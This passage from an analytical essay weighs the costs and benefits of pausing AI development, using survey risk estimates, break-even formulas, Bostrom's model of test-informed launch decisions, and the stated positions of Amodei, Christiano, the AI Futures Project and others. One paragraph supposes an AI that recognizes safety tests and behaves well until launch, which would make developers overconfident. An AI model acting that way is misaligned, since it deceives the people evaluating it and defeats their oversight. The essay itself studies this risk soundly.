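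When we calculate the value of a pause, the starting risk should be the risk without one, which can differ from a forecaster's overall estimate. Suppose a forecaster thinks the risk is 40 percent without a pause and 20 percent with one, and gives a pause a 50 percent chance. The forecaster's overall estimate will be 30 percent, but the calculation should start from 40 percent.

The expert survey put the risk at 2 percent under slow progress and 10 percent under rapid progress, but that difference should not be treated as the benefit of a pause either. AI in the slow scenario is only a capable assistant, so it is less dangerous but also less useful. A pause postpones the rapid scenario, and makes it safer only if people use the time to prepare. The experts' written answers give some support to the idea that extra time would help, since optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises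 the risk by leaving policy and society less time to adapt.

None of these survey estimates is strong evidence on its own, because answers can vary enormously with the wording of the question and also depend on who is asked. In one 2023 survey, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5 percent when respondents had to give a percentage, but about 750,000 times lower when they had to give odds of the form "1 in X". At the Harvard event described in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, the audience's median estimate was around 50 percent before anyone had spoken, ten times the researchers' median on a nearly identical question.

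The table converts the estimates for people alive today. The lower end of each takeover range assumes that half of humanity dies and the survivors lose nothing.

| Estimate | Published chance | Range to use as the launch risk |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023, median | 5% | 2.5–5% |
| AI researchers, 2023, mean | 16% | 8–16% |
| AI experts, 2026, rapid progress, by 2100 | 10% | 1–10% |
| People working on existential risk, 2026, median | 25% | 13–25% |
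| Hubinger, within a decade | over 10% | over 10% |
| Christiano, at full speed | 50% within three years | at least 25% |
| AI Futures Project, at full speed | 75% | 38–75% |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | near certainty | near 100% |

The ranges for the researchers and the people working on existential risk may be too low, since some respondents presumably allowed for the possibility that nobody ever builds superintelligence.

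### A one-year pause for people alive today

Let p be the launch risk, g the fraction of it that a year of safety work removes, and c a person's chance of dying during the year, 0.75 percent. The pause changes a person's chance of reaching a good future by

g·p·(1 − c) − c·(1 − p).

The part before the minus sign is the reduction in risk for people who live through the year. The part after it is the deaths during the pause, which again count only where an immediate launch would have gone well.

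The table gives the result in percentage points. A plus sign means that the pause helps.

| Launch risk | 1% safety progress per year | 10% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | −0.75 | −0.74 | −0.70 |
| 1% | −0.73 | −0.64 | −0.25 |
| 5% | −0.66 | −0.22 | +1.8 |
| 10% | −0.58 | +0.32 | +4.3 |
| 25% | −0.31 | +1.9 | +12 |
| 75% | +0.56 | +7.3 | +37 |

Setting the formula to zero gives break-even risks of 43 percent, 7 percent and 1.5 percent for the three rates of progress. A quicker check is whether the pause removes more than 0.75 percentage points of risk. It puts the break-even risks at 75, 7.5 and 1.5 percent, so it works well unless safety progress is very slow. The two methods disagree at 1 percent progress because the launch is so dangerous near the break-even point that people who die while waiting would have had a high chance of being killed by it anyway.

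The calculation behind these numbers assumes that the pause stops development everywhere and that existing models do no harm while it lasts. It also assumes that a successful launch would have saved everyone who dies during the year, which overstates the harm from waiting. It leaves out lost income and the danger of other catastrophes, which understates that harm.

Only four of the 18 results can change sign if c varies between 0.12 and 1.46 percent, the low and high estimates of the total harm from a year's delay. At the high estimate, a 10 percent risk with 10 percent progress no longer justifies a pause. At lower values of c, pausing becomes worthwhile at a 5 percent risk with 10 percent progress and a 1 percent risk with 50 percent progress, and at the lowest values, also at a 25 percent risk with 1 percent progress.

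At the AI researchers' median risk estimate of 5 percent, whether to pause depends on the rate of safety progress. Someone who accepts that estimate should favor the pause only if a year of safety work removes more than about 14 percent of the risk. If the risk is 75 percent, removing a quarter of a percent of that risk would be enough.

### The same pause on the impersonal view

If the aim is for humanity to survive and keep control of its future, c is the yearly chance that something other than AI ends that future, roughly 0.01 to 0.1 percent. A permanent loss of control then counts in full even if most people survive it, so the calculation uses 75 percent for the AI Futures Project's estimate.

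| Safety progress per year | Break-even risk for people alive today | For humanity's future, 0.1% background risk | For humanity's future, 0.01% background risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 43% | 9% | 1% |
| 10% | 7% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 1.5% | 0.2% | 0.02% |

On this view, the researchers' median risk estimate is high enough to justify a one-year pause in every case except the one that combines very slow safety progress with the higher background risk.

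### Averaging over uncertain risk

Few people are sure of their estimate. Suppose someone thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the launch risk is 1 percent and a 20 percent chance that it is 50 percent. The weighted average is 10.8 percent, and 10 of those 10.8 points come from the possibility that the risk is 50 percent.

At 10 percent safety progress, a one-year pause loses 0.64 points if the risk is low and gains 4.6 if it is high. For someone who is 80 percent confident that the risk is low, the average is a gain of 0.4 points, so this person should support the pause even while expecting it to prove unnecessary. The high-risk possibilities affect the average most because an unnecessary pause loses at most about 0.75 points in this calculation, while a necessary one can gain many times that.

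For the same reason, the median of a survey is the wrong number to use. With 10 percent progress, a one-year pause loses 0.2 points at the researchers' median of 5 percent and gains 1 point at their mean of 16.2 percent. The mean gives full weight to respondents who chose extreme numbers carelessly, but somebody who considers each respondent equally likely to be right should still use it.

Averaging the risk alone works only if safety work is equally productive in every case, and it may not be. The risk might be low because alignment is easy, in which case a year of work removes half of it, or high because alignment is hard, in which case a year removes only 1 percent. The pause then loses 0.25 points in the easy case and gains 0.12 in the hard one, which averages to a loss of 0.17 under the same 80 to 20 odds. Averaging the risk and the rate of progress separately would wrongly give a gain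 of 3.6 points. Anyone who gives a range of risks should therefore say how fast safety work would go at each of them.

Uncertainty also makes it hard to choose how long to pause. If safety progress is 10 percent a year in both cases and the yearly death rate stays at 0.75 percent, the best single delay for the 80 to 20 odds is 4.6 years. That is a poor choice in either case, because the best delay is zero if the risk is 1 percent and about 19 years if it is 50 percent. Learning the true risk before choosing would be worth about 5 points on average, far more than the one-year pause.

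### A rule that responds to tests

Bostrom models how developers might learn about the risk. When developers first have a system they could launch as superintelligence, nobody in the model knows how dangerous it is. The risk is 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent, with each value equally likely and an average of 50 percent. Developers run a test each time safety work has removed another 20 percent of the remaining risk. As before, the chance of failing a test equals the system's risk at that moment.

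By the first test, safety work has multiplied every possible risk by 0.8, so the average risk is 40 percent. A system with a 0.8 percent risk passes 99.2 percent of the time, and one with a 79.2 percent risk passes 20.8 percent of the time, so a pass makes the lower risks more likely. Multiplying the probability of each possible risk by the chance of passing at that risk, then rescaling so that the probabilities sum to one, gives an average risk of 24 percent after a pass. Using the chance of failing instead gives 64 percent after a failure.

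| Tests so far | Average risk without test results | If every test is a pass | If every test is a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 24% | 64% |
| 2 | 32% | 13% | 56% |
| 3 | 26% | 9% | 47% |

After two failures, developers should be more worried than they were at the start, even though their work has removed more than a third of the risk. Three passes reduce the average to about a third of what it would be without tests.

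Every 0.05 years, or about 18 days, developers in Bostrom's model choose whether to launch or wait. He finds the best choice at the last date for each possible set of test results, then works backward to the start. This gives a rule, such as launching once the system has passed enough tests and otherwise continuing to work. In most of his scenarios, the expected delay under the best rule is short but not zero, typically a year or two at most unless the system started out very dangerous.

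He compares this rule with the best fixed delay for someone with the same initial uncertainty and no tests. The rule does better, sometimes because it allows an earlier launch and sometimes because it lowers the risk at launch. The percentage improvement looks small, which he attributes partly to the tests being rare and insensitive. They can distinguish a terrible system from one that isn't obviously terrible, but can't reliably distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one.

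The faster safety work goes, the sooner the next test comes. In the earlier example of a burst phase, safety work removes risk at 75 percent a year for three months and at 30 percent a year for the next 12. The first three tests take about 14 months, and the fourth comes almost four years later because progress has slowed to 5 percent a year. That long wait makes the third test a good time to decide whether to launch. With a 3 percent discount rate, life twice as good after launch and Bostrom's death rate, the break-even risk at the slower pace is 37 percent, so developers should launch after three passes and keep waiting after three failures. With the middle estimate of the harm from delay, the break-even risk is 7 percent, and even three passes aren't quite enough to justify launching.

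The biggest doubt is about the tests, because an AI that can recognize a test may behave well until launch. If a system's chance of failing a test is only a quarter of its risk, passing the first test lowers the average risk from 40 percent to 37 percent instead of 24 percent. Developers who took the result at face value would launch much too early, and further passes on the same kind of test would only make them more confident.

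Bostrom also starts from higher risks than most surveys report, since three of his seven risk levels are 80 percent or higher. Someone who starts with lower risks would need fewer passes before launching.

### Where the main positions fall

People's positions in 2026 differed in more than their estimates of the risk. The table lists the inputs they stated, along with those of one campaigner who wrote before GPT-5 came out.

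| Position | Risk | What extra time achieves | Rivals | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Serious, but can become very small | A year or two could greatly reduce it | Authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first | Slow down without stopping |
| AI Futures Project | 75% at full speed | Very low risk takes many years | A deal with China is probably necessary | Pause now, then negotiate |
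| Christiano | A coin flip over three years at full speed | No single current approach has better than even odds | Spies could steal models and methods | Stop improving algorithms until security is better |
| Campaigner | About 0.01% for GPT-5 | Not stated | Not stated | Pause when a new model's risk exceeds 0.01% |
| Donald Trump | Not stated | Guardrails can help | Whoever wins AI wins | No slowdown |

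Amodei doesn't give a number for the risk here, but his view of safety research puts him near the right-hand column of the first pause table. If a year halves the risk, a pause that worked would benefit people alive today at any risk above 1.5 percent. His objection to stopping must therefore rest mainly on concern about rivals, or on a belief that pacing would gain most of the same time with less harm. He also says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI can't be built safely, so his position depends partly on safety research continuing to succeed.

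The AI Futures Project's estimate falls in the bottom row, where a working pause is beneficial at all three rates of progress. The project's dispute with Amodei is therefore partly about how long safety work will take and partly about China. Lifland infers that Amodei expects a domestic slowdown to be enough, but concedes that Amodei never says so. That inference is questionable because coordination with authoritarian governments is the third step of Amodei's plan. The two also disagree about the order, as Lifland wants the US to pause first, partly to show China that it is serious.

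How much risk a delay removes depends on what is delayed. Anthropic has committed, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using a new model for AI research. Lifland estimates that this would delay AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks if the company kept it up throughout the takeoff. At the rate in Gan's scenario, four weeks of safety work removes about 8 percent of the later hazard. Delaying a single large training run by six weeks would delay such AI by only two or three days, because other research continues, and would remove less than 1 percent of the hazard.

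Christiano, by contrast, told Patel that his reason for stopping is weak security, which could make it impossible to slow down later because China could steal the models and race ahead. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that Christiano estimates fixing this would take months at least, and possibly six to 12. A pause to improve security can be worthwhile even if it does nothing for alignment. Suppose a later pause would reduce risk by 15 percentage points if it worked, and better security raised its chance of working from 30 to 60 percent. The security work would then reduce expected risk by 4.5 points, compared with a loss of at most about 0.75 points from a year's delay.

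Opponents of delay disagree with these three for unrelated reasons. If LeCun is right that the risk is effectively zero, no pause for safety can be worthwhile, whatever the other inputs are. Trump argues that the US leads China and should stay ahead because "whoever wins AI, wins" (quoted in Hendrix, 2026, *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*).

The strength of that argument depends on the risk. Suppose losing the lead to China would be a third as bad as an AI catastrophe. At a 10 percent risk and 10 percent safety progress, a one-year pause has no net benefit if it has a 3 percent chance of losing the lead. At a 75 percent risk, that chance would have to be about 22 percent. Many people who work in national security seem to think the danger is already too high for a race. In *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, a 2026 survey by the Institute for Security and Technology,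 61 percent of respondents put the chance of an AI catastrophe at or above their threshold for continuing to push for US leadership.

Support for slowing down doesn't require an extreme estimate of the risk. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favored slowing or stopping frontier development. If their estimates are still close to the 2023 median, many must expect safety work to be productive, care about future generations or use a lower figure for the harm from delay. They may instead have become more worried since 2023.

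The campaigner's threshold of 1 in 10,000 for each new generation of models reflects a disagreement about values. Another participant in the discussion objected that even this risk amounts to 800,000 expected deaths. That many people already die worldwide in less than five days, so anyone who counts only people alive today, and thinks AI would prevent these ordinary deaths, should accept the risk rather than wait a week.

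The threshold of 1 in 10,000 is also stricter than any of the break-even risks calculated above for humanity's future, the lowest of which is 0.02 percent. It makes sense only if background dangers are smaller than assumed in those calculations. A third participant believed they were, and put the annual chance of extinction through nuclear war at about six in a trillion. If all other dangers to humanity were that remote, almost any AI risk would justify waiting for safety work that could reduce it, and a threshold of 1 in 10,000 would be too high. The campaigner relied on Ord's much higher estimates and was willing to accept more AI risk if there were a concrete plan for using AI against pandemics and other threats.
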